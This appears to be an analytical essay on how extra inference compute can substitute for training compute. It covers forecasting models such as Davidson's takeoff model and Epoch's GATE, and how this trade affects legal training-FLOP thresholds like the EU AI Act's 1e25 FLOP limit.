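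By 29 October 2026 the number of solved problems had risen to 17, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from the more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. At least some of the problems that Astra failed to solve could therefore be solved by other systems or with larger budgets, though these solutions fall outside the benchmark's protocol and can't be used to extend its curve.

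Older models have also reproduced some of the ten new results in mathematics and computer science that OpenAI announced for Astra in August 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said that the public version of Claude Fable reproduced about half of them within 24 hours from a generic prompt, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*. A commentator quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* said that both Sol and Fable had proved one of the ten in their ordinary chat interfaces.

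Alpöge was speaking about his own employer's model, and neither report compares the budgets. The people who repeated the work also knew which problems a model could solve, so they avoided paying for attempts at the rest. Failed attempts accounted for nearly all of the cost on the Erdős problems.

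## Forecasting models that allow the trade

Forecasts of advanced AI cover nearly all human mental work, so a forecaster allowing for extra inference needs an exchange rate and a span that hold well beyond one game or benchmark. Villalobos and Atkinson tried to supply them in 2023. Their survey of techniques includes fits for Hex and AlphaCode, and they give forecasting as one reason for the survey, since human-level AI might take much less training if people accept using more compute to run it. Tom Davidson's takeoff model, also from 2023, and Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) go further by including inference compute in the forecast itself.

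### Rates and spans for different tasks

Villalobos and Atkinson sort tasks by how well they suit extra inference. The last column of the table shows one of their ranges divided by the other.

| Kind of task | Training saved | Extra inference | Implied exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks, unless they need specific facts or a very particular skill such as rhyming | about 1 OOM | 1 to 2 OOM | 1 to 2 |
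| Tasks that involve step-by-step reasoning or split into easier parts | about 2 OOM | 2 to 3 OOM | 1 to 1.5 |
| Tasks where checking an answer is cheap and failed attempts do no harm | 3 to 4 OOM | 5 to 6 OOM | 1.25 to 2 |

The rows have nearly the same exchange rate but very different spans. These are expectations for models like GPT-4, based on a few experiments, and the evidence for the bottom row came only from programming and formal proofs. Villalobos and Atkinson doubted that many economically important tasks belong in that row, though they named hacking and chip design as possible exceptions. They also expected that developers could make the opposite trade on most tasks, cutting inference compute by at least 1 OOM in return for 1 to 2 OOM more training compute.

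A span ends where the marginal rate reaches the 6-to-1 cut-off. The marginal rate is the number of orders of magnitude (OOM) of inference compute a developer must add to save one further OOM of training compute. At the cut-off, reducing training compute by another fifth (0.1 OOM) means quadrupling inference compute (0.6 OOM). The average rate over the whole span is much lower. The choice of 6 is a convention, since the point at which a developer should stop depends on how much people will use the model.

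### Why the savings rarely add up

The spans of several techniques generally can't be added together, because techniques that work through the same mechanism interfere with each other. For example, tree search and repeated sampling both run the model more times, so a developer who already does one probably gains less from the other. The spans nearly added up in Hex, but Villalobos and Atkinson regard that as a special case.

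Overtraining has the same problem with pruning, a way of shrinking a network after training. In the version they studied, developers train the network, remove the weights closest to zero, reset the others to their starting values and train again. If each round removes a fraction x of the remaining weights, n rounds multiply training compute by:

(1 − (1 − x)^n) / x

Ten rounds of pruning that each remove 20% of the remaining weights leave about 11% of the original weights and take about 4.5 times the training compute. The developer uses 0.65 OOM more training compute to save almost 1 OOM of inference compute. But overtraining also saves inference compute by reducing the number of parameters, so pruning can probably remove fewer weights from a small, overtrained network.

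Villalobos and Atkinson expect a good combination of techniques to save 2 to 3 orders of magnitude of compute, unless the task's solutions are easy to check. They don't expect a span of more than 3 to 4 orders of magnitude even if researchers find more techniques like these. Part of that range doesn't help a forecaster lower a training requirement, because pruning and overtraining save only inference compute.

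How much training compute a developer can still save also depends on how much inference compute current models already use. GPT-3 and Chinchilla were near the middle of the combined range. They used neither pruning nor overtraining, so they took a lot of compute to run, but they also used no search or long reasoning, so developers could still add these to save training compute. Reasoning models already include some of that saving. A forecaster who starts from a 2026 model that already writes thousands of tokens before it answers can't apply the whole range again.

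### How the span changes with scale

Extrapolating to much larger models requires knowing whether the span stays the same as they grow. Villalobos and Atkinson found three patterns.

When models are far from a perfect score, the span tends to stay constant, as it does when developers vary the balance between parameters and data. For this case they suggest a formula that economists use for inputs that partly replace each other, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function. In its usual form, with T for training compute and I for inference compute, it reads:

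performance = (a × T^ρ + b × I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

If ρ is negative, T^ρ shrinks towards zero as T grows, so more training eventually stops helping unless inference grows too. Multiplying both T and I by ten raises performance but doesn't change the shape of the equal-capability curve on logarithmic axes.

The span shrinks near a perfect score, as it did in Hex. Villalobos and Atkinson also put code generation with a limited number of submissions in this group, although their fit to AlphaCode showed no change with scale.

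The third pattern, a span that grows with scale, appeared only in code generation with unlimited submissions, where the fitted span grew by 0.75 OOM for every OOM of training compute. GPT-3 took about 3e23 FLOP to train, 12.5 OOM below a requirement of 1e36. Extending the fit that far would add more than 9 OOM to the span, and a training requirement would then mean very little. Villalobos and Atkinson had little confidence in the fit even over the range they plotted. They expect a constant or shrinking span of one or two OOM in most cases, which is a much safer basis for a forecast.

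### Davidson's takeoff model

Davidson's model for Open Philanthropy starts from a training requirement and simulates how spending, chips, algorithms and automation develop until somebody meets it. He wanted to estimate the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. He weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020.

His best guess is that AI able to do every cognitive task as well as a human professional ("AGI") would take 1e36 FLOP to train. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, he starts from the biological anchors median of about 1e35 FLOP for transformative AI and adds 1 OOM because he expects AGI to be harder. AI that can do 20% of the tasks would take 1e32 FLOP to train. Each AGI would use 1e16 FLOP per second when it runs. These figures assume 2020 algorithms. Later improvements count as extra "effective compute",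 so one FLOP with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software.

Davidson also distinguishes between performing a task and automating it. AI can perform a task if one copy can do it, but automating the task takes enough copies to replace everybody who does it. He defines AGI by what a model can do without using extra running time to make up for less training, so full automation can come before AGI if developers make that trade.

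Davidson cites Jones's Hex study, AlphaCode and the GSM8K experiment as evidence that extra inference compute could replace some training compute. His examples imply different exchange rates. In one, a model with a tenth of the required training compensates with 100 times the thinking time, so 2 orders of magnitude (OOM) of inference compute replace 1 OOM of training compute. In another, 2 OOM of inference compute replace 2 OOM of training compute. He thinks longer thinking could reduce the training needed for full automation by 1 to 3 OOM, possibly more. His forecasting model caps this saving, and he lists the cap last among the seven parameters that matter most for the speed of takeoff.

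In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of an earlier draft complained that Davidson had switched the trade off even though the results were very sensitive to it. The draft had argued that experiments support the trade for "at least a few OOMs" and that theory seemed to allow it almost indefinitely. The reviewer's own theoretical analysis allowed no more than about 3 OOMs, which is also the top of the range that Davidson published.

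Even if the trade works indefinitely in principle, it may still have a practical cap. For example, a chess program with no training could play perfectly by examining every line to the end of the game, but no computer could ever finish the search.

### From 1e36 FLOP to a workforce

Davidson estimates that by the time somebody can train AGI, there will be enough computation to run about 10 trillion copies. He doesn't spell out the arithmetic in his summary for Open Philanthropy, but a training run of 1e7 seconds, or nearly four months, reproduces the figure if the same hardware then runs the model:

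1e36 FLOP / 1e7 seconds = 1e29 FLOP per second

1e29 FLOP per second / 1e16 per worker = 1e13 workers

Suppose the developer stops at 1e34 FLOP instead. The hardware for a run of that size supplies 1e27 FLOP per second, enough for 100 billion workers at the original 1e16 FLOP per second each. But the model has had 100 times less training than it needs, so each worker has to think for longer. Davidson's example assumes a one-for-one trade, so each worker uses 1e18 FLOP per second and the hardware supports 1 billion. At the Hex rate of 1.2, each worker needs about 250 times the original compute, and the hardware supports about 400 million.

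For a saving of s OOM at an exchange rate of r, the general formula is:

workers = 1e13 × 10^(−(1 + r) × s)

Each order of magnitude (OOM) of training compute saved reduces the number of workers by 1 + r OOM. The number falls by 1 OOM because a smaller training run comes with less hardware, and by another r OOM because each worker uses more of that hardware.

| Training run (FLOP) | Workers at the old running cost | Rate of 1 | Rate of 1.2 | Rate of 2 |
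|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e36 | 10 trillion | 10 trillion | 10 trillion | 10 trillion |
| 1e35 | 1 trillion | 100 billion | 63 billion | 10 billion |
| 1e34 | 100 billion | 1 billion | 400 million | 10 million |
| 1e33 | 10 billion | 10 million | 2.5 million | 10,000 |

If full automation takes the output of a billion AGIs, the developer can save 2 OOM of training compute at a rate of 1, 1.8 OOM at a rate of 1.2, and 1.3 OOM at a rate of 2. Saving 3 OOM, the top of Davidson's range, would leave far too few workers at any of these rates. However, Davidson expects the largest training run to use about 10% of the world's AI computation a few years after investors recognise what AI is worth. With ten times the hardware, the possible saving rises to 2.5 OOM at a rate of 1 and 2.3 OOM at a rate of 1.2.

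A short span would matter more than any of these differences. If the trade works for only 1 OOM, the developer has to train with at least 1e35 FLOP. The hardware could then run 100 billion workers at a rate of 1, or 63 billion at 1.2. That is many times more than the economy needs, but the developer couldn't use the surplus to reduce training compute any further.

### When the requirement is smaller

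This spare capacity comes from the size of the training requirement. Anyone who can train with 1e36 FLOP must own an enormous amount of hardware, and a smaller requirement implies less. The next table repeats the calculation for lower requirements, using the hardware of one training run, an exchange rate of 1.2 and the same amount of compute to run each worker. It ignores the limit the span would impose.

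| Requirement (FLOP) | Workers when training ends | Possible saving with 1 billion workers left | Possible saving with 100,000 workers left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e36 | 10 trillion | 1.8 OOM | 3.6 OOM |
| 1e33 | 10 billion | 0.5 OOM | 2.3 OOM |
| 1e31 | 100 million | none | 1.4 OOM |
| 1e28 | 100,000 | none | none |

The trade therefore brings full automation forward most for forecasters who expect it late. Davidson also ran his model with a median requirement of about 1e31 FLOP, which moved the median date for full automation from 2043 to 2033. With a requirement that low, the hardware from one training run could not replace all human workers even without the trade. He similarly warns that with a requirement below 1e28 FLOP, there might be too few AGIs to speed up research much.

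AI research needs far fewer workers than the whole economy. Davidson estimates that only tens of thousands of people develop software for the most advanced AI systems, so the last column is more than enough to replace them. Unless the requirement is very low, developers could use the trade in their own research long before anyone could use it everywhere.

### The supply and price of inference

The calculation assumes that roughly as much hardware is available for running AI as for training it. This assumption has some support. Villalobos and Atkinson cite a study of Google's data centres in which inference took 60% of machine-learning computation during sample weeks in 2019, 2020 and 2021. Epoch AI argues that the trade should keep the two amounts roughly equal, as long as the exchange rate is near 1.

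Ordinary chatbot use takes little computation by the standards of these forecasts. Villalobos and Atkinson give the example of 300 million people who each send one query a day, with 1,000 tokens per query. That comes to 110 trillion tokens a year. On a model the size of GPT-3, this takes about 3.8e25 FLOP, enough to run only about 120 of Davidson's workers for a year.

Each worker also has to be worth what it costs to run. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson notes that an Nvidia A100 chip rented for $1 an hour and delivered about 1e14 FLOP per second. At that price, a worker that uses 1e16 FLOP per second costs $100 an hour. Replacing 2 OOM of training compute with inference compute raises this to $10,000 an hour at a rate of 1, and to about $25,000 an hour at a rate of 1.2.

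Davidson assumes that AI will cost less than people by the time it can do their work, because he expects computation to keep getting cheaper. In his best guess, FLOP per dollar initially doubles about every three years and software efficiency about every two and a half, so the cost of a given amount of work halves roughly every 16 months. At that rate, work that costs $10,000 an hour would take about ten years to fall to $50 an hour. That is soon enough if AGI arrives in the 2040s, but a big obstacle if the training requirement is low and somebody meets it within a few years.

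The price of a given level of AI capability has recently fallen much faster, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year on Epoch AI's rough estimate. At that rate, the same fall would take two to three years. Davidson also acknowledges that the first AI able to do a valuable task may be very expensive to run, and that heavy demand could push chip prices back up.

### Five years sooner, and ten

Including the trade brings full automation forward by about five years in Davidson's best-guess scenario. Without help from AI, he expects the effective compute of the largest training run to grow by about 0.5 OOM a year on average, so five years of growth is about 2.5 OOM, which is within his range for the saving in training compute.

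AI would be speeding up progress by then, which complicates the match. In the best-guess scenario, crossing the last 4 OOM takes about five years and progress is fastest at the end, so skipping the final 2 OOM should save less than two and a half years. The rest of the gain presumably comes from earlier stages. If less capable AI can also make up for missing training by thinking longer, it starts to automate research and attract investment sooner.

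In his summary for Open Philanthropy, Davidson puts the median year for AGI at 2043, compared with 2053 for biological anchors with the same distribution of training requirements. The trade is one reason for this ten-year gap, which should not be confused with the five-year effect. Davidson's model also allows more spending on the largest training run and includes early AI speeding up research and economic growth.

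In a separate comparison with the requirement fixed at about 1e36, his date is 2044 and the biological anchors date is 2050. He estimates that early AI makes the date about six years earlier and faster growth in training spending makes it about two years earlier, while other parts of the model push it later. These comparisons use different scenarios and definitions, so subtracting one from another does not give the contribution of the trade.

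### GATE: choosing how much to train and how much to run

Davidson assumes how quickly investment will grow and what share of the world's chips the largest training run will use. *GATE* simulates both. Each year, a hypothetical planner decides how much to save and how much to invest in chips, research and ordinary capital to maximise the present value of everything people will consume.

The model has three parts. The first converts investment into effective compute, accounting for the costs of expanding production quickly. The second estimates how much labour AI can replace, given the amounts of training and inference compute. The third calculates economic output, some of which the planner reinvests. Users can change the main assumptions, including how much compute full automation requires and whether workers who lose their jobs to AI find new ones.

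*GATE* separates two effects of automation. AI becomes able to do a larger share of tasks (the "extensive margin"), and more digital workers become available for the tasks it can already do (the "intensive margin"). A planner with a fixed stock of chips therefore has to choose between training a larger model and running more copies of an existing one.

Davidson's model includes a formula that shows why this choice matters. If AI automates a share x of tasks, people can concentrate on the rest and output rises by a factor of at least 1 / (1 − x). Adding more AI raises output further, but the tasks that only people can do hold it back. With Davidson's best guess about this bottleneck, output can't rise by more than a factor of:

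1 / (1 − x)^3

At 50% automation, the increase is therefore between 2-fold and 8-fold. Running more copies can bring it closer to 8-fold, but going beyond that requires AI that can do more kinds of task. This could come from more training, or from giving the existing model longer to think, if the extra time lets it do new tasks.

Inference compute replaces training compute only when it is spent on extra thinking time. A forecaster who counts all inference compute as extra workers and then again as extra thinking time counts the same chips twice.

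*GATE* is useful for studying the trade because it includes the cost of hardware. A hundredfold increase in inference requires chips, factories and data centres that the planner could have used for something else, and building them faster costs more. However, the planner is idealised as benevolent and, in the basic version, able to foresee the future. An optional extension makes the planner uncertain about how much compute automation will require. Ryan Greenblatt, who built the GPT-4o search system for ARC-AGI, reviewed the paper for Epoch AI and disagreed substantially with its modelling choices, possibly because he viewed the evidence differently.

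Both models also reduce all algorithmic progress to a single multiplier on compute. The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* tested this with published results for two network designs, the older LSTM and the transformer. The transformer's advantage grew with training compute. The reviewer calculated that assuming a constant multiplier between 1e24 and 1e36 FLOP would understate the benefit of one such change by a factor of about 150. That is about 2.2 OOM, as much as the whole saving Davidson expects from the trade.

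### A thousand copies in place of one better worker

Davidson's example counts total output, so it doesn't show how much work each copy of a smaller model must do. If developers scale parameters and data together, a model trained with 100 times less compute has a tenth of the parameters. Each copy then uses 1e15 FLOP per second, so 1e27 FLOP per second can run a trillion copies. For these to match a billion AGIs, every thousand copies must together do the work of one AGI.

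Many copies of a smaller model might match a larger model on some tasks, if a reliable checker can pick out one success among a thousand attempts or if the job splits into easier parts that the copies can share. But extra attempts achieve little where the smaller model almost never succeeds, as on the hardest questions in the MATH experiment by Snell and colleagues.

Davidson's model includes a penalty for working in parallel. He assumes that ten researchers make more progress in ten years than a hundred make in one, and he ranks the size of this penalty third among the parameters that affect takeoff speed. But the penalty applies to adding researchers of a given ability to the same effort, so it can't be used to determine whether a thousand weaker researchers equal one better one.

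The penalty makes the trade more attractive in one respect. Extra copies add little, so the developer loses less by running fewer of them and letting each think for longer. For example, if research speed grows with the square root of the number of workers, going from 10 trillion workers to 1 billion, a factor of 10,000, slows research by a factor of only 100.

### Work that has to happen in order

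A single copy of the smaller model could also do all the extra thinking itself. It would have to think about a thousand times longer, so at the same speed a one-hour task would take nearly six weeks. Faster chips would shorten this, and Davidson's model gives AI researchers some credit for thinking faster than people. Otherwise the developer has to divide the work among copies, which helps only with the part that doesn't have to happen in order. If a share q of a project is sequential, n copies reduce the time it takes to:

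q + (1 − q) / n

With q at 10%, ten copies finish in 19% of the original time and a thousand copies finish in just over 10%, which is the lower limit for any number of copies.

Davidson acknowledges that software progress could stall because experiments need a lot of compute or because training runs take months. His model treats compute for experiments as a separate limit on software research, so more thinking can't replace the experiments. The two may also compete for the same chips.

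Physical equipment imposes a similar limit on the rest of the economy. He makes what he calls a wild guess that unlimited AGIs with no additional equipment would speed up progress in hardware research about a hundredfold but raise world output only about sixfold.

The sequential limit is probably less serious for a forecast of full automation than for a forecast of rapid research, because an economy can run billions of slow workers in parallel on separate jobs, while a research programme in which each result determines the next question has to proceed one step at a time.

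### The tasks that resist the trade

Spans measured on narrow tasks can also mislead because full automation includes every task. The reviewer suggested picturing this with a map by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and Davidson adopted the idea in the *Takeoff speeds report*. Each kind of work is a piece of land whose area represents its economic value and whose height represents how hard it is for AI. The water rises as training compute grows, and AI automates the work that the water covers.

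Extra inference lowers each piece of land by the span for that task. An invented example with three tasks shows the result:

| Task (invented) | Training needed without extra inference | Span in training compute | Training needed with extra inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing software that must pass tests | 1e36 FLOP | 3 OOM | 1e33 FLOP |
| Planning a project in steps | 1e36 FLOP | 2 OOM | 1e34 FLOP |
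| Judging a case from long experience of similar ones | 1e35 FLOP | 0 OOM | 1e35 FLOP |

The requirement for automating all three tasks falls only from 1e36 to 1e35 FLOP, although the requirements for two of them fall by 2 and 3 orders of magnitude. The task that was easiest at the start is now the hardest. Averaging the measured spans would greatly overstate the saving.

Real tasks do differ in this way. Even Villalobos and Atkinson's most modest rule excludes tasks that need specific facts. In later tests by the UK AI Security Institute, unusually large token budgets helped on command-line tasks but not on medical questions. Researchers have measured spans mostly on tasks that are easy to score, and so are probably easier than average to improve with extra attempts.

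*GATE* has a similar difficulty. It uses a simple, fixed set of tasks, and its developers acknowledge that it doesn't capture how the ease of automation differs between manual and cognitive work, or between routine and non-routine work.

Davidson estimates that the trade could cut the training compute required for full automation by 1 to 3 orders of magnitude. Full automation includes the task that is hardest to automate, so the saving depends on how far inference compute can replace training compute on that task. The saving seems more likely to be near 1 order of magnitude than 3, unless it turns out that the hardest cognitive work can be checked reliably or split into easier parts.

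Larger savings are plausible for partial automation. In the invented example, AI can write the software with 100 times less training than it needs to do everything. The trade lowers some requirements much more than others, which widens the gap between the first large economic effects and full automation. Davidson finds that if the final requirement is held fixed, a wider gap makes the transition slower but also makes it end sooner, because the early systems have longer to speed up the development of later ones. This speedup is likely to begin with programming, which is a large part of AI research and often comes with tests.

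## Legal thresholds set in training FLOP

Governments use training compute to decide which AI models to regulate. A regulator has to choose one threshold, which gives developers a reason to reach the same capability with less training compute if they can. These thresholds are therefore a practical test of whether a single amount of training compute can stand for a capability.

### What the limits count

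| Rule | Training compute | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 1e25 FLOP | The provider has to evaluate the model, report serious incidents and secure it against attack |
| US executive order (revoked) | 1e26 FLOP | The developer had to report to the government |
| California's SB 53 | 1e26 FLOP, plus a revenue test | The developer has transparency duties |
| Proposed treaty, monitoring | 1e22 FLOP | The run needs declaration, approval and oversight |
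| Proposed treaty, post-training | 1e23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Proposed treaty, training | 1e24 FLOP | Prohibited |

The European Commission's official copy of *Article 51* of the AI Act gives the EU limit. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives the American figures. The Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the treaty. According to Ruiloba Portilla, it would halt the development of superintelligence until developers can do it safely.

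Under EU law, a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this of any general-purpose model that took more than 1e25 FLOP to train. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the provider can rebut the presumption with evidence such as benchmark results, but not with its safety measures. The Commission can also designate a model below 1e25 FLOP as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" but prefers it because providers can estimate it fairly easily, even before training starts. Their estimates may be wrong by up to 30%, or about 0.1 OOM.

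Under the guidelines, providers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities before deployment. This includes the inference compute they use to generate private training data. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. It does not have to count the compute used for evaluations, for training reward models, or for training the parent model in distillation, where a new model learns to reproduce an existing model's outputs.

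The exception for parent models can greatly reduce the compute counted for a new model. Suppose a developer trains a model with 500 billion active parameters on 5e25 FLOP, then has it write a trillion tokens to train a new model with 20 billion parameters. Writing the tokens takes 1e24 FLOP and training on them takes 1.2e23, so the new model's counted compute is about 1.1e24 FLOP. That is about a ninth of the EU limit, although the model depends on a training run that used five times the limit. The guidelines aren't binding, and the Commission could still designate the small model.

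Inference compute used after deployment doesn't count towards any of these limits. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU limit, the revoked American order and a British code of practice, and finds that none of them attaches an obligation to inference. That is true of what triggers regulation but less true of the obligations that follow, because, as Ord points out, the EU's code of practice requires developers of the most advanced models to take inference compute into account.

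### Inference in deployment and inference in the lab

Ord argues that extra inference can undermine training limits in two ways, one of which is that users can run a finished model for longer. In his example, a model trained with 1e24 FLOP uses 10,000 times more inference compute and performs like one trained with 1e27. Its capability rises, but its training compute, which the regulator checks, stays the same.

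Cost would do little to prevent this on a few tasks. A model of Chinchilla's proportions trained with 1e24 FLOP has about 90 billion parameters, so a 1,000-token answer takes about 1.8e14 FLOP. Using ten thousand times as much compute would cost about $5 at the chip price Davidson used, or about $50 if the chip ran at a tenth of the speed he assumed. Ord expects the threat to come first from people who need high performance on a few tasks, such as finding information that would help them make chemical or biological weapons.

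It is less certain that the extra compute would achieve so much. Ord acknowledges that gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude of extra inference, but he argues that developers are finding ways to use more. His example is OpenAI's o3, which used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. But those are different models, so the comparison doesn't show what 10,000 times the compute does for either one. On ARC-AGI, the higher setting of o3 preview used 172 times as much compute as the lower one and scored 12 points higher.

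The other way is to use the extra inference inside the lab. A developer runs a model for longer than usual, collects the best answers, trains a model to produce them directly, and repeats the process with the improved model. AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way. Each round was 25,000 games played with search, and Ord calculates that there were about 1,160 rounds. Within 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

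Using more inference in deployment does not change the weights, so it only selects another combination of training and inference compute that was already available. Training the model on the better answers that extra inference produces updates the weights, so the model then needs less inference for the same performance. If this takes less compute than ordinary training would, it shifts the whole equal-capability curve.

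Suppose a capability takes 1e14 inference FLOP per problem with a model trained on 1e25 FLOP, or 1e15 with a model trained on 1e24.

1. The developer has the smaller model solve a billion problems at 1e15 FLOP each, which takes 1e24 FLOP.
2. The developer trains it to give the same answers at 1e14 FLOP each. Training takes three times the compute per token, so this adds 3e23.
3. If the training works, the model now has the capability at 1e14 FLOP per problem, after 2.3e24 FLOP in total instead of 1e25.
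4. Users can still give it 1e15 FLOP per problem, and it might then perform like a model trained on 1e26.

A regulator who counted only changes to the weights would record 1.3e24 FLOP. The EU guidelines would give 2.3e24, which is more accurate but still under a quarter of the limit. If the developer trained a new model from scratch in each round, a literal reading of the exception for parent models would reset the count each time.

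The treaty's separate limit on post-training addresses this more directly. In the example, the second step takes 3e23 FLOP, three times the limit. With a tenth as many problems, that step would take 3e22 FLOP, and the run would be legal unless the 1e23 FLOP used to generate the answers also counted.

Ord is unsure whether the process would work for language models. It could level off quickly, need ever larger models, or help only in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. Ruiloba Portilla could not observe the process in public data but found conditions that favour it. Developers have roughly halved the size of their models, relative to Chinchilla's proportions, every 15 months. The cost of running one set of benchmarks has fallen by a median factor of 73 a year, although his other estimates range from 27 to about 32,000. Some of that fall comes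 from better hardware, which makes generated data less expensive without reducing the FLOP that a regulator would count.

Ord also worries that a company could improve a model in this way without outsiders knowing, because the EU limit requires oversight only once the company places the model on the EU market. Ansari cites a legal analysis concluding that the Act covers internal use with only narrow exceptions, but adds that nobody has worked out how the Act's duties would apply to inference.

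### Setting the limit lower

Ruiloba Portilla argues that training limits remain useful because gains from inference level off and more heavily trained models score higher at every token budget. If inference can replace only a limited amount of training, regulators can lower the training limit by that amount. Ruiloba Portilla wrote the analysis on a MIRI fellowship but says it doesn't necessarily reflect MIRI's views.

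With a span of 1 to 2 OOM, a model trained with 1e24 FLOP may perform like one trained with 1e25 to 1e26 FLOP. The next table shows the correction at Ruiloba Portilla's exchange rate of 1.4. The last column assumes that the regulator wants no model to be more capable than one trained with 1e25 FLOP and run with ordinary amounts of inference.

| Span in training compute | Extra inference used | A 1e24 model performs like | Limit needed |
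|---|---|---|---|
| 1 OOM | 25 times | 1e25 | 1e24 |
| 2 OOM | 630 times | 1e26 | 1e23 |
| 3 OOM | 16,000 times | 1e27 | 1e22 |

The row that applies depends on the danger. A limit meant to prevent every dangerous capability has to allow for the task where inference compute can best replace training compute, unlike a forecast of full automation. Villalobos and Atkinson suggested that hacking may be one of the tasks with the longest spans, 3 to 4 OOM. Ruiloba Portilla's data can't rule that out, because he did not study repeated sampling with a filter, the method that produced those spans. A correction of 1 to 2 OOM may therefore be too small for cyber-attacks.

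The span may also be too large for other tasks. If the regulator chose 1e25 FLOP after seeing what reasoning models of that size can do, the threshold already accounts for a good deal of inference compute, and subtracting the full span would count that compute twice.

The finding that heavily trained models stay ahead supports the EU limit more than the treaty's. EU law is concerned with the most advanced models, and the Commission says that this category isn't defined by a fixed level of capability. If every developer can add inference, the models with the most training will probably still lead, and a training limit will identify them. The treaty is meant to keep everyone below a dangerous level of capability, so a small model that reaches that level by running for longer is a problem even if a larger one would do better.

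Lower limits also affect many more models. Reducing the EU limit by 2 OOM would bring it to 1e23 FLOP, which the Commission already uses as an indicator that a model is general-purpose and describes as typical for a model with about one billion parameters. Nearly every general-purpose model would then have to meet rules written for the most advanced ones. The treaty's limit is already low enough to cover OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which took about 4.9e24 FLOP to train, but not its smaller one, gpt-oss-20b, which took about 5.5e23.

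Ord considers using two limits, 1e26 FLOP for models in general and a lower one, such as 1e24, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. He worries that a second limit would complicate the rules. It would also make little difference in practice, because nearly every leading language model now has such training and would be subject to the lower limit.

### Scoring training and inference together

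Ellis-Mohr and colleagues propose replacing the training figure with a score that includes both kinds of compute, which they call "straightforward, albeit imperfect":

score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

The rule of thumb in Ord's Forethought essay is one version of this, with a = 1 and b = 0.7. All combinations with the same score lie on a straight line on logarithmic axes, and the exchange rate is a / b everywhere on that line.

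Unlike the measured curves, a straight line puts no limit on how much inference can substitute for training, so a weak model's score rises even when the extra inference achieves nothing. The Pythia models solved no programming problems with 10,000 attempts at each, yet with Ord's weights that many attempts would raise a model's score by 2.8, the same increase as 630 times more training. Ord warns against relying too heavily on such formulas, partly because the benefit of inference depends on the task. For medical questions, where the UK AI Security Institute found that extra tokens soon stopped helping, b should be close to zero.

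A deployed model also has no single figure for inference compute. The same model may generate 1,000 tokens for one user and 100 million for another. The second use takes about 5 OOM more compute, which adds 3.5 to the score, more than the difference between the treaty's limit and a training run of 1e27 FLOP. A developer can estimate training compute in advance but can't know how users will run the model, especially if anyone can download the weights. Ord objects that a limit on such a score would regulate how people use a model, whereas current limits regulate the model itself.

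If a regulator assigned every model the same inference budget, the second term would be constant and the score would rank models by training compute alone. The regulator could avoid this by using the largest amount of inference that still helps each model, but finding that amount requires extensive tests. Those tests would measure the model's capabilities directly, making the score unnecessary.

Ord suggests relying more on such tests, with large inference budgets. EU law allows this because the Commission can designate a model based on its capabilities, but he says California's law doesn't. The results would still depend on the budget. On the simulated company network, Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, so even a test with that budget can miss what a better-funded user could achieve.

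Regulators could also supervise inference itself. Ansari examines twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict it, and finds that fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use. Ansari considers none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, which is a serious weakness for a treaty between states.
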